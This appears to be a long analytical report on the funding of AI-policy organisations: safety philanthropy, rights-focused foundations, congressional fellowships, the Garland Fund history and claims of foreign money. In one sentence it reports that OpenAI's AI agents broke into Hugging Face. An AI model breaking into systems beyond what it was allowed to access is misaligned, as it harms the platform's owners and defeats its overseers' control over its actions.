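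Coefficient's own accounts allow a rough correction. Berger wrote that its giving rose by more than half in 2025, to over $1 billion, so the 2024 total was probably around $670 million. AI's share was about 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, or 31% over the two years. At 31%, about $1.2 billion of the $3.9 billion would have gone to AI. That estimate is probably too high, because Coefficient spent a smaller share of its money on AI in earlier years.

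A stricter recount would include only AI safety, leave out forecasts, and count each dollar once, when the original donor commits it. Coefficient's published commitments for 2024, 2025 and August 2026 come to $871 million. Buterin's gift brings the total to $1.54 billion. This is a minimum, because it leaves out everything Tallinn and FTX gave, as well as Coefficient's grants before 2024 and in the other months of 2026. The full figure could plausibly exceed $2 billion.

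| Count | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Weiss-Blatt, 2023 | About $500 million | Existential risk from AI, without FLI's $665 million |
| Weiss-Blatt, later summary | $883 million | Existential risk from AI, without FLI's $665 million |
| Weiss-Blatt, both counts revised | $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion | The two counts above, each with FLI's money added |
| Weiss-Blatt, 17 October 2026 | $2.879 billion | Past grants and projections |
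| Bull Moose Project | $5.9 billion | Coefficient's grants, political donations and other giving |
| Stricter recount | At least $1.54 billion | Coefficient's AI commitments for 2024, 2025 and August 2026, plus Buterin's gift |

Coefficient supplied about 71% of the money in Weiss-Blatt's October 2026 count and about 57% in the stricter recount. Buterin's gift makes up more than half of Weiss-Blatt's revised total of $1.1 billion. One source supplied most of the money in each count, so the critics are right that the funding is concentrated, even where their totals are wrong.

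### The charge from the right

In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed Americans' distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Eva Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that he cited Weiss-Blatt's work and a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans. Sacks attributed the gap to "propaganda money".

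The poll is poor evidence for that. China and the United States differ in many ways that could affect how people see AI, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the grants. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, raised another problem. He told Fortune, which published Roytburg's article, that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the donors talk about. If the donors were trying to shape the public's fears, they don't seem to have succeeded.

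Weiss-Blatt's own argument is stronger. She has mapped hundreds of organisations that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development, and she argues that they were created from the top down rather than by a grassroots movement. A senator who hears the same warning from five institutes may think they reached it independently, when one funder chose to support all five. Coefficient often starts organisations, which partly supports her argument. But the map also includes university labs and blogs, and groups can share a donor or vocabulary without coordinating what they say.

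Responding to Sacks, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Fortune that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed "some unprecedented risks". The spokesperson said that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view and that the organisation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on those risks. The statement did not address how much of the field's money came from one funder.

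Berger took up that point in 2026, telling Smith that safety infrastructure such as Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support" and that governments were slow to build their own. His example was from July, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse what happened. The episode makes it harder to dismiss the donors' worries as invented, though it doesn't show how likely extinction is.

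Sacks was still making the charge in September 2026. The researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated".

The right's complaint of political bias has some basis in how Good Ventures gives. Luke Muehlhauser ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and policy. Posting as lukeprog on the Effective Altruism Forum after the 2024 election, he wrote that Good Ventures had indicated it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center advocacy on AI. He added that his team regularly recommended such work to other donors, and that the shortage was of promising proposals, not money. Another participant replied that these limits still gave new groups a strong reason to avoid working with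 the right. That would be a partisan selection effect, but it falls well short of Buzzetti's claim that the organisations "blocked the hiring of Republicans".

Some of the people making the charge are themselves funded by groups with a stake in AI policy. When the New York Post publicised the Bull Moose figures, it quoted Nathan Leamer, who accused a "huge ecosystem" of pushing doom without regard for the consequences (excerpted in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*). Leamer runs Build American AI, which is funded by the industry-backed super PAC Leading the Future. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that by October 2026 the super PAC was losing ground to rivals that favour AI safety.

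### The charge from the left

Critics on the left tend to start with the donors' beliefs. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the fullest version of this argument in a 2024 paper on the "TESCREAL bundle". The acronym covers a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres trace the movements' shared values to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that these values drive the effort to build human-level AI, and that its backers use the language of safety to avoid accountability while their systems harm marginalised people and concentrate power.

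The people who build AI overlap with those who worry about it, as Thiel's early donations suggest. In October 2026 Josh Marshall wrote in Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists are everywhere in both groups. But the history of an idea can't show whether it is true. Advanced AI might be dangerous even if everyone who first said so had objectionable reasons for caring.

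Natasha Lennard puts more of the blame on the companies. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), she argues that offering people a choice between apocalypse and redemption means asking them to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Her complaint would apply even if Moskovitz and Tallinn had never made a grant. She also assumes that concern about extinction takes attention away from other harms, an effect that critics assert more often than they measure.

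In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, made a complaint that is easier to check, calling AI safety a "near-monoculture". Campos and Schiff partly accept this and attribute it to rationalist culture, which has a shared blog (LessWrong), its own norms of debate and a taste for quantitative reasoning. They also report the criticism that only a minority of people at the field's two founding centres, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had backgrounds in technical AI research. In their account, AI safety developed as a project led by elites, unlike the mass movements around climate change and animal welfare.

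Donors did not have to change anyone's mind to produce that result. Muehlhauser has written that since 2010 he has thought superintelligence would probably kill or severely disempower everyone if anyone built it under roughly current conditions. He held that view before Moskovitz and Tuna's grantmaking organisation started in 2011, and he later helped decide which groups working on AI policy would get money. A field can become uniform in this way, especially if the largest funder hires from the same circles as the groups it funds.

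Open Philanthropy disputed that it funded only people who agreed with it. Its spokesperson Mike Levine said in 2023 that its grantees on AI policy included "many who don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks". He was answering questions about its funding of staff for Congress, the most controversial use of its money.

### The Horizon fellows

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) described a programme, run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, that paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had in effect created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million that year for what became the first group of fellows. The arrangement was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work in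 Congress or the federal government.

Many of the placements were in offices that worked on AI legislation. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to lead on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license companies that develop advanced AI, had a fellow who had come directly from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, on the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, and at the think tanks RAND and CSET.

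Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, which monitors the federal government, called this a conflict of interest. He argued that fellows should not work on issues where the organisation paying them has its own policy goals, or draft laws that might benefit their backers. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected more to the money going through Horizon, which he thought looked like an attempt to hide its source. He compared it to a pro-Israel lobby funding foreign policy staff through a foundation that seemed independent.

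Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship had no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. He said Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but did not say what share of its money still came from there. Levine said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even when Horizon's founders were consulting for it. He would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent beyond the first $3 million. Both men pointed out that other organisations, such as TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for fellows in Congress.

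An older document complicates the denial about screening. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy wrote that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". In the same document, it said that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. The stated interest would tend to attract applicants who already cared about the funder's subject, though it is not a test of belief.

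Politico showed who paid the fellows and where they worked, but not that they changed any bill. Open Philanthropy's website said they would help with "drafting legislation", and at least two attended a Senate forum on AI in September 2023 that was closed to the press and the public. The offices of Blumenthal and Heinrich said that the senators made their own decisions. Young's office said its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology and had little to do with AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on a law about computer chips and scientific research, and the committee later hired that person full-time. Still, a free specialist helps set a small office's agenda by changing what it has time to work on.

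Critics worried most about licensing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push for licences that only the largest developers could obtain. Levine answered that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller firms, which build less dangerous systems. The two companies disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". It is therefore not obvious which policy the fellowships should have promoted if they were meant to serve the companies' interests.

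The clearest lobbying in Politico's account came from RAND, a think tank. In April 2023, the month RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy to study risks from advanced AI, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said that the draft was not final and that its rules prevent any funder from influencing its analysis. The timing doesn't show that the grant led to the proposal. Alstott was already well known as an effective altruist, so Open Philanthropy may simply have funded an institution whose staff shared its concerns.

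Both supporters and critics of the network told Politico that it had grown because Congress lacked technical staff. Zwetsloot said he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. After the 2024 election, Muehlhauser wrote that Horizon fellows regularly worked with Republicans and would probably do so more once the party controlled the White House and both houses of Congress. Coefficient has since expanded in Washington, hiring Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress, to lead its work on US AI policy.

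The politics of the complaint have changed too. In 2023 critics feared that the fellows would help leading AI companies write rules that favoured those companies. The Bull Moose Project now objects to fellowships that Coefficient funds in the Senate, the Pentagon and other agencies because it sees them as part of a network, centred on Anthropic, that opposes the Trump administration's AI policy.

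## The view that large foundations steer rights-focused groups

Foundations such as Ford and MacArthur pay for much of the work that rights-focused groups do on AI. Conservatives say these foundations use nonprofits to advance left-wing politics. Many scholars and activists on the left say the money pulls groups away from protest and towards moderate, professional work such as lawsuits and policy papers. The best-known example of this effect is a 1930 grant, which left an unusually full record of letters and minutes.

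### Who pays for rights work

Most of the fortunes behind these foundations are older than the AI industry. Ford's came from cars, MacArthur's from insurance and property, and the Packard Foundation's from the computer maker Hewlett-Packard. George Soros set up the Open Society Foundations with his hedge fund profits. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, backs both the Omidyar Network and Luminate, which gives to groups working on digital rights. The Mozilla Foundation owns the company that makes the Firefox browser. That company earns most of its income from a search deal with Google, so Mozilla's grants for scrutinising big tech companies depend partly on Google's money.

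Some of the older funders now have a financial stake in AI as well. According to *AI Claims Political Neutrality* (Lucas, 2026), the Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought about 50,000 shares in Anthropic, and the Ford Foundation bought $5 million worth in March 2024.

In October 2025, ten American foundations launched Humanity AI and committed $500 million over five years. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists the members as the Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, the Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment. They chose five priorities: democracy, education, the humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Each member must make grants in at least one of these, and the coalition wants to reduce AI developers' influence over the technology,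 according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025).

The $500 million consists of "aligned" grants that members make on their own and a shared pool that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages. The launch announcement did not give each member's share or the amount members would have spent on AI anyway.

The shared pool made its first grants, worth $8 million, in May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten groups that received $500,000 each. They include the AI Now Institute, CDT, the Partnership on AI, the Council on Foreign Relations, the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice, Kinfolk Tech and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works with community researchers. TechEquity got its grant to hold the technology industry accountable, the Pulitzer Center to help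 journalists report on AI, and Student Defense to write guidance for colleges. The remaining $3 million went to AI Civics, a project in which Data & Society will bring people together in libraries to discuss how communities can influence AI.

MacArthur has also announced $10 million in aligned grants of its own. Its *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* lists $2 million each for Brookings, the London School of Economics and AI Now's work on national security. It also lists Data & Society and the Pulitzer Center. AI Now therefore gets money from MacArthur, Ford and a pool to which both belong. If AI Now fell out with either foundation, it could lose a direct grant and that foundation's support in the pool.

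European groups have their own pooled fund, the European AI & Society Fund, which started in 2020. Its early backers included Ford, Luminate, Mozilla and Open Society, so the European groups it funds may still rely on the same donors as American groups.

### Compared with safety funding

Ten years ago, funding for rights-focused and safety-focused AI groups was of roughly the same order of magnitude. By 2017, the AI ethics fund that Joichi Ito helped run had raised $26 million, some of it from the Knight and Hewlett foundations, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). On the safety side, Open Philanthropy began making AI grants in 2015, and Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million that year. Safety funding has since grown much faster.

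| In 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Humanity AI |
|---|---|---|
| Planned spending on AI | More than $1 billion | About $100 million, if members spread the pledge evenly |
| Source of the money | Mostly Moskovitz and Tuna | Ten foundations |
| A grant to a research group | $22.7 million to Epoch AI | $500,000 to AI Now |
| What that grant is for | General operating support | Policy research on AI's effects on labour, climate and government |

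The table leaves out smaller donors on both sides. Open Society, Luminate and others give to rights-focused groups outside Humanity AI, but together they would have to give about $900 million a year to close the gap.

The foundations could afford to spend more on AI. Ford has a $16 billion endowment, and US law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which for Ford would be $800 million. Most large foundations stay close to that minimum. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) puts the 2024 median payout of the 144 private foundations with more than $1 billion at 5.1%. AI is a minor interest for most of these donors. A rights-focused group can apply to more of them than a safety-focused group can, but it usually gets less from each and has to raise money more often.

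### Complaints from right and left

Lucas, who writes for the conservative Daily Signal, looked at who funds three groups that advise Anthropic on election safeguards. Ford and the Omidyar Network had given money to one of them, the Collective Intelligence Project. Its advisory council includes a former executive director of the campaign group MoveOn and a Democratic Party fundraiser. The council's membership is better evidence of political leanings than the donor list. But Lucas did not identify any advice to Anthropic that a donor had changed. Anthropic replied that it works with groups whose funding and affiliations span the political spectrum.

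Conservatives made similar complaints a century ago. In the 1920s and 1930s, critics of the American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund, described it as the centre of a "red network" out to destroy religion, the home and free government (Witt, 2022, *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History*). A House committee warned of "communists" and "pacifist plotters" on the fund's board. Some directors were in fact Communists, though they were often outvoted.

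Critics on the left have accused bigger foundations of using grants to make activist groups more moderate. The writer Robert Allen argued in 1969 that the Ford Foundation used its grants to move the Congress of Racial Equality from black power to black capitalism. Grossmann, who interviewed two scholars of the subject for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, extended the complaint to the farm workers' movement of Cesar Chavez and Dolores Huerta. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis and a co-author have written that foundation leaders wanted change, "but not so much as to upend the entire system".

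Newer critics often complain that foundations are timid. Collins and colleagues, at the left-wing Institute for Policy Studies, accuse many large donors of "capitulation" to the Trump administration, a term they use to include keeping quiet and bending a foundation's mission to stay safe. They disclose that their institute has a grant from the Wallace Global Fund, so at least one foundation funds criticism of foundations. Larry Kramer, who used to work at the Hewlett Foundation, also calls today's foundations fearful in *Wherefore Art Thou Philanthropy* (2025). If these critics are right, a watchdog may lose money because its donor fears the government, even if the donor agrees with everything the watchdog says.

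Lucy Bernholz, who directs Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that foundations should be paying for AI safety testing but were instead pressing nonprofits to adopt AI tools for efficiency. It is awkward for a group to campaign against a company's products while learning to use them at its donor's request.

### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

Charles Garland turned 21 in 1920 and refused an inheritance of about $1 million, blaming private property for much of the world's unhappiness. Roger Baldwin, who had just founded the ACLU, persuaded him to take the money and let a board of radicals and liberals give it away. The Garland Fund opened in 1922. Garland told the directors not to use conditions or promises to control what recipients did, and at first the board considered only proposals that groups sent in.

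The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) was then mainly fighting lynching. Francis's *The Price of Civil Rights* counts how often four subjects came up in the minutes of NAACP board meetings from 1911 to 1940: racial violence, labour, education and voting. Racial violence came up most often in every year until 1931. After that, education rose sharply and became the dominant subject.

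The Fund's first grants to the NAACP, totaling $3,365.50 in 1922 and 1923, supported the campaign against lynching that the NAACP was already running. They paid for publicity for a federal anti-lynching bill, which passed the House but died in the Senate. In 1924 James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP and was the Fund's only Black director, sent the other directors five recommendations, with anti-lynching work first and fairer funding for Black schools last.

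In May 1929 the directors stopped accepting applications and began paying only for projects that a director or a board committee sponsored. Francis treats this as the turning point because it let the Fund design programmes for the groups it supported. The treasurer, Morris Ernst, had pushed for the change, complaining that hardly any project excited the board. That October a committee of Johnson, Ernst and the journalist Lewis Gannett proposed a civil rights campaign costing about $300,000. The smallest item in the budget was $10,000 for work against lynching.

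The proposal soon shrank to $100,000, and Ernst pressed Walter White of the NAACP for a revised plan. White replied that Ernst's wishes were unclear to him, but that if Ernst spelled them out, "I will give you what you want". When he sent the draft, he added that he had "no pride of authorship". Francis reads these letters as reluctant obedience. Before the Garland Fund, no foundation had given to the NAACP and no donor had given it $1,000 or more, so White could hardly refuse.

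The directors approved the plan in 1930 by six votes to five. It covered lawsuits over schools, segregated railway cars, juries and housing, but dropped work against lynching. The stock market crash destroyed much of the Fund's wealth, and the NAACP received barely $30,000 in the end. Charles Hamilton Houston, who took over the campaign in 1934, had $10,000 for two issues, schools and transport. He decided the money was enough for only one and chose schools. Twenty years later the campaign led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, in which the Supreme Court ruled school segregation unconstitutional.

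### Who changed whom

The letters are good evidence that a funder reshaped a grantee's plan, but they don't show that the NAACP would otherwise have stayed focused on lynching. In March 1930, White reminded Johnson that the NAACP had people ready to bring lawsuits, and the two he named, in El Paso and Virginia, were fighting for the right to vote in primary elections. The crash did more than the directors' preferences to cause the last step, from several issues to schools alone, and Francis accepts that some narrowing was inevitable by then. The minutes don't settle the matter either, because a board with a grant for school lawsuits would naturally spend more time discussing schools.

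John Fabian Witt, a legal historian at Yale, used to argue that the NAACP had co-opted the Fund. Johnson sat on the committee that proposed the grant, and *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)* (Witt, 2025) describes these committees as having almost complete control over grants in their fields, with more and more of the money going to insiders' projects. Francis counters that Johnson had to be careful as the board's only Black member, and that the Fund took three of the five seats on the joint committee that oversaw the grant.

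Witt now thinks that who co-opted whom matters less than how the groups around the Fund changed one another, which he calls "mutual remaking". Black organisations learned from industrial unions how to organise workers, and the unions learned how much white workers' racism hindered them. This is a fair description of the wider movement, but it doesn't fully address Francis's question of who chose the NAACP's priorities.

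The vote was also close. The Communists on the board and their allies, who by then included Baldwin, wanted the money for groups that favoured self-determination for Black people in the South. If the NAACP had refused to change its plan, the money might well have gone to those groups. It is much less likely that the board would have paid for a bigger campaign against lynching.

Historians also disagree about whether school lawsuits were the moderate choice. Garland thought the gifts to the NAACP weren't radical enough, and one Communist director called Houston an "Uncle Tom". The legal scholar Michelle Adams rejects that view in *The Radical Fund Behind Brown* (2025). She argues that Nathan Margold, the lawyer who first planned the campaign, was attacking the way southern states spent Black taxpayers' money, and she calls it "facile" to dismiss the cases as a middle-class project that philanthropy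 paid for.

Francis makes the strongest claim, writing that *Brown* would never have happened without the Fund. Kramer is more cautious about the Fund's impact in general. He says some of Hewlett's grants were plainly decisive while others supported work that would have happened anyway, and that it is very hard to tell which is which when a group has several funders. It is even harder when a $30,000 grant comes two decades before the result.

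### How much room grantees have

If Francis is right about the NAACP, a foundation has most control when it designs the project and the recipient cannot get money elsewhere. Humanity AI meets the first condition in part. In September 2026 it invited applications for another $10 million, in grants of $75,000 to $1 million lasting up to three years, and described the call as an invitation to communities "to set the agenda" (Humanity AI, 2026). In *Do Foundations Co-opt Civil Rights Organizations*, Francis (2015) had similarly hoped that leaders of civil rights organisations, not foundation staff, would write the movement's agenda.

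Applicants to Humanity AI have real freedom to choose their methods. Its *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) even gives the example of workers fighting AI surveillance in their workplace. But the call covers only three of the coalition's five priorities, leaving out democracy and security, and it excludes projects that are mainly research. A community group worried about police use of facial recognition would struggle to qualify. The lead applicant must also be a 501(c)(3) charity, so a trade union would need a charity to lead its application. Applications closed on 21 October, and Humanity AI has not yet announced the winners.

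The earlier grants look more like support for work the recipients had already chosen. MacArthur's money is meant to "help scale" AI Now's work on national security and to deepen Data & Society's work on public participation. That wording suggests MacArthur picked groups already doing work it favored, although a group that wants a grant has good reason to describe its plans in the donor's terms.

Foundations do not always back the mildest option. The Omidyar Network has supported antitrust lawsuits against Google and helped petition California's attorney general to examine OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Lawsuits are still work for professionals, and the law professor David Pozen has suggested that tax rules since 1969 push foundations towards them. Witt doubts it. He compares a movement to a baker whose recipe needs both flour and butter.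 If flour gets cheaper, the baker makes more pie with the same proportions. By that reasoning, cheaper lawsuits leave more money for protest. The argument fails, as Witt concedes, if members of the movement disagree about the right mix of lawsuits and protest, because cheaper lawsuits then favour the people who already wanted lawsuits.

Groups can keep a position that nobody funds, but they may lose donations because of it. The NAACP went on lobbying Congress for an anti-lynching law through the 1930s, though the school cases took most of its resources. In the 1920s, wealthy donors had avoided the NAACP because of its radicalism, while five foundations, including Rockefeller and Carnegie, supported the more cautious National Urban League. Keeping an unfunded position may be harder now. Collins and colleagues cite a survey by the Center for Effective Philanthropy in which 69% of nonprofits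 reported funding cuts in 2025.

A group has more independence when its donors disagree with one another. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank that works on AI policy, has taken $1.7 million from Packard, a member of Humanity AI, and $976,000 from Coefficient, according to Lucas. The conservative Bradley and Scaife foundations each gave it more than $300,000 a year in 2023 and 2024. The think tank's president, Zach Graves, told Lucas that no funder supplies more than 10% of its revenue and that its work shapes what funders think about AI, "not the other way around". Packard's grant would exceed 10% of revenue in any year when revenue was under $17 million, so Graves was probably spreading the grant over several years or describing a different year.

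EleutherAI, a small nonprofit lab that studies how AI systems make decisions and works on AI policy, also takes money from both camps. Its backers include Open Philanthropy and the Omidyar Network, as well as the AI companies Hugging Face and Stability AI. Stella Biderman, who leads it, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that a venture capitalist had offered to raise $100 million if the lab gave up its charitable status. EleutherAI turned down the offer, which was worth more than 30 times its annual budget.

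## The view that foreign governments buy influence through AI groups

Republican politicians, tech investors and industry groups claimed repeatedly in 2026 that foreign money, mainly Chinese, was behind American opposition to AI. Most were talking about campaigns against data centres, but the accusations extended to AI watchdogs. China has a plausible motive, since it competes with the United States in AI and would gain if its rival built fewer data centres. The lack of a known payment doesn't prove there were none, because a hostile government would try to hide its payments and American charities rarely have to name their donors.

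People who make the charge often lump together money from foreign governments, foreign private donors, international bodies, and a group's own government. Private donors, such as Swiss or British billionaires, may have aims unrelated to their governments'. International bodies such as the EU answer to many governments at once. A group that takes money from its own government is also supposed to watch how that government uses or regulates AI.

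### What governments give

Access Now, the digital rights group that left the Partnership on AI in 2020, is a US charity, but more than half its money in 2025 came from governments in other countries. Access Now's *Funding* lists grants and other income totaling $15.7 million for that year, including about $8.5 million from governments. Sweden's aid agency, Sida, gave $3.2 million, Canada and Denmark about $1.2 million each, and the Netherlands about $0.9 million. Governments gave almost the same amount in 2024, $8.3 million.

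Governments mostly pay Access Now for particular programmes. Since the start of 2023, it has labelled no government grant "core organizational support", its term for general operating support. All $3.4 million of core support in 2025 came from private donors, led by the Open Society Foundations and Luminate. The purposes listed for government grants include digital security, internet shutdowns, Ukraine and Myanmar, and AI does not appear in any of them. Canada's current project, described in Global Affairs Canada's *Grants and Contributions*, pays for security help for human rights defenders and for advocacy against surveillance and spyware. Grants like these affect how much work Access Now does on spyware, but they give a government no obvious say over its views on AI.

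Sida still has some leverage, because it supplied a fifth of Access Now's income in 2025. Other groups depend on that money too, since Access Now uses Swedish and Dutch funds to make grants. Access Now says the recipients don't have to agree with its positions.

Access Now's list of funders since January 2023 includes no EU programme, UN agency or US government department. Unlike groups abroad that relied on US support for "internet freedom", it therefore did not lose funding directly when the US cut foreign aid in 2025.

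Governments also fund technical safety research across borders. A grant from the UK AI Security Institute's £27 million Alignment Project is foreign government money for any recipient outside Britain. These grants are hard to call covert influence, since Britain announced them and stated their purpose.

Some critics think the American government, not a foreign one, is behind AI safety groups. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) objects that METR works with the think tank RAND, which gets more than half its funding from the federal government. But METR can work with RAND without taking a federal grant. A watchdog that did depend on federal money would also have had reason to play down AI's dangers in 2026, because President Trump was attacking people who warned about them.

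The most detailed accusation that a government paid for a think tank scholar's words is about Korea rather than AI. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Sue Mi Terry, a former CIA analyst, with secretly working for South Korea. According to Mayer Brown (2024), prosecutors alleged that over more than a decade she gave South Korean intelligence officers access, information and advocacy in return for luxury handbags, expensive meals and thousands of dollars for her think tank. They also alleged that she published articles containing phrases the South Korean government had supplied. If true, that would probably be an influence effect. But the Justice Department has since halted the prosecution (Law360, *DOJ To Drop Foreign Agent Case Against Ex-CIA Analyst*), so the allegations remain unproven. South Korea is an American ally and a major chipmaker, and think tanks that write about chip exports may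 get money from governments with similar interests.

### The claims about Chinese money

Many of the accusations rest on *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI*, which the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a nonprofit that mainly promotes the cryptocurrency industry, published in May 2026. Its author, Sam Lyman, used to advise Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and write his speeches, according to Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback*. Lyman describes three forms of foreign influence: Chinese and Russian state media, a network of nonprofits that Neville Roy Singham funds, and donations from foreign billionaires. The state media stories, which blame data centres for higher electricity bills, are open propaganda that China and Russia can publish without paying an American group.

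Singham is an American who made his money in technology and now lives in Shanghai. Lyman cites a Fox News estimate that he gave about $278 million to six US nonprofits between 2017 and 2023. His network includes the People's Forum, an activist group, and Tricontinental, a research institute that since 2021 has criticised American efforts to restrict China's access to chips. The network also supplied about a quarter of the budget of CodePink, an anti-war group that now campaigns against data centres.

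This is good evidence that a donor sympathetic to China pays for opposition to US policy on AI, but it doesn't show that the Chinese government supplies the money. The People's Forum has said that Singham sold his company and gave away most of the proceeds. Lyman's main evidence that the money comes from the Chinese government is a charge sheet in a case against an Indian news site, in which the Delhi police called that government the network's "ultimate paymaster". This is a police allegation, not a court's finding, though Senator Tom Cotton repeated the phrase when he asked the Justice Department to investigate.

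The billionaires in Lyman's report are European. He writes that foreign-linked charities, including those of the Swiss businessman Hansjörg Wyss and the British businessman Alan Parker, have given more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups. He says a "significant portion" now goes to groups leading the campaign against data centres. The only total he gives for opponents of data centres is the $39 million that 12 groups received from foreign donors, which is less than 2% of the $2 billion.

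Wyss gave nearly $14 million to four groups that signed a December 2025 letter calling for a national moratorium on new data centres, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Foreign Donors Fuel US Data Center Opposition, Records Show*. More than half went to the Indivisible Project, and most of the rest to Americans for Financial Reform and the Sierra Club. All four work on much more than AI, so the totals don't show how much paid for campaigns against data centres. One of Wyss's grants to the financial reform group's education fund, for $1.26 million, dates from 2024, before the letter.

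Some private foreign money does reach AI watchdogs. Parker's Oak Foundation gave Access Now $600,000 in core support in December 2023. Lyman's report includes the AI Now Institute because it published a guide to help local campaigners stop data centres. Lyman does not say that foreign money paid for the guide, and he calls this part of the campaign "domestic".

Lyman also points out that the moratorium bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez appeared only 107 days after the letter and made similar demands. He takes the speed as a sign of coordination. But more than 230 groups had signed the letter, and politicians who agreed with it could copy its demands without anyone paying them.

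Jason Smith, who chairs the House Ways and Means Committee, went further than Lyman, saying his committee had "tracked down Chinese money" in nonprofits that organise protests against data centres, according to NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*. Singham funds the groups Smith had named before. Nomani and Mizell (2026), in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*, reported that Smith and another committee chair, John Moolenaar, urged the IRS in September to investigate. *Soros Groups Orchestrated China-Funded Scheme To Harass Seattle Data Center Developers* (Catenacci, 2026) describes a class action, filed in November, that accuses George Soros's Foundation to Promote Open Society of a Chinese-backed scheme to obstruct data centres in Seattle. Those claims are also only allegations.

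None of the published reports behind the charge shows the Chinese government paying an AI watchdog or an American group that opposes data centres. According to E&E News' *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition*, the reports that House Republicans cited when they asked the FBI for a briefing describe shared messages, funding ties and similar beliefs, but not direct coordination.

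### How the accused answer

Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who is investing in a huge data centre in Utah, claimed that two local organisations were working for the Chinese government. The communications director of one, Alliance for a Better Utah, said O'Leary had claimed there was evidence that it received millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party. According to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, NPR's reporters checked the group's tax returns and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. The other organisation, a political consultancy, also denied the claim. O'Leary did not answer NPR's questions.

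China-linked operators did try to join the debate, but through fake accounts rather than nonprofits. OpenAI banned a group of accounts that had used ChatGPT to write posts against data centres while posing as Americans. It thought a private Chinese company was probably running them for provincial governments. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, said the debate already existed and that he saw no sign the operation had succeeded. OpenAI needs data centres, so it had little reason to play the operation down.

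Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that he and his colleagues "haven't found much". He couldn't rule out secret payments to influencers, but he thought China didn't need to make them, because the opponents were real people with real opinions.

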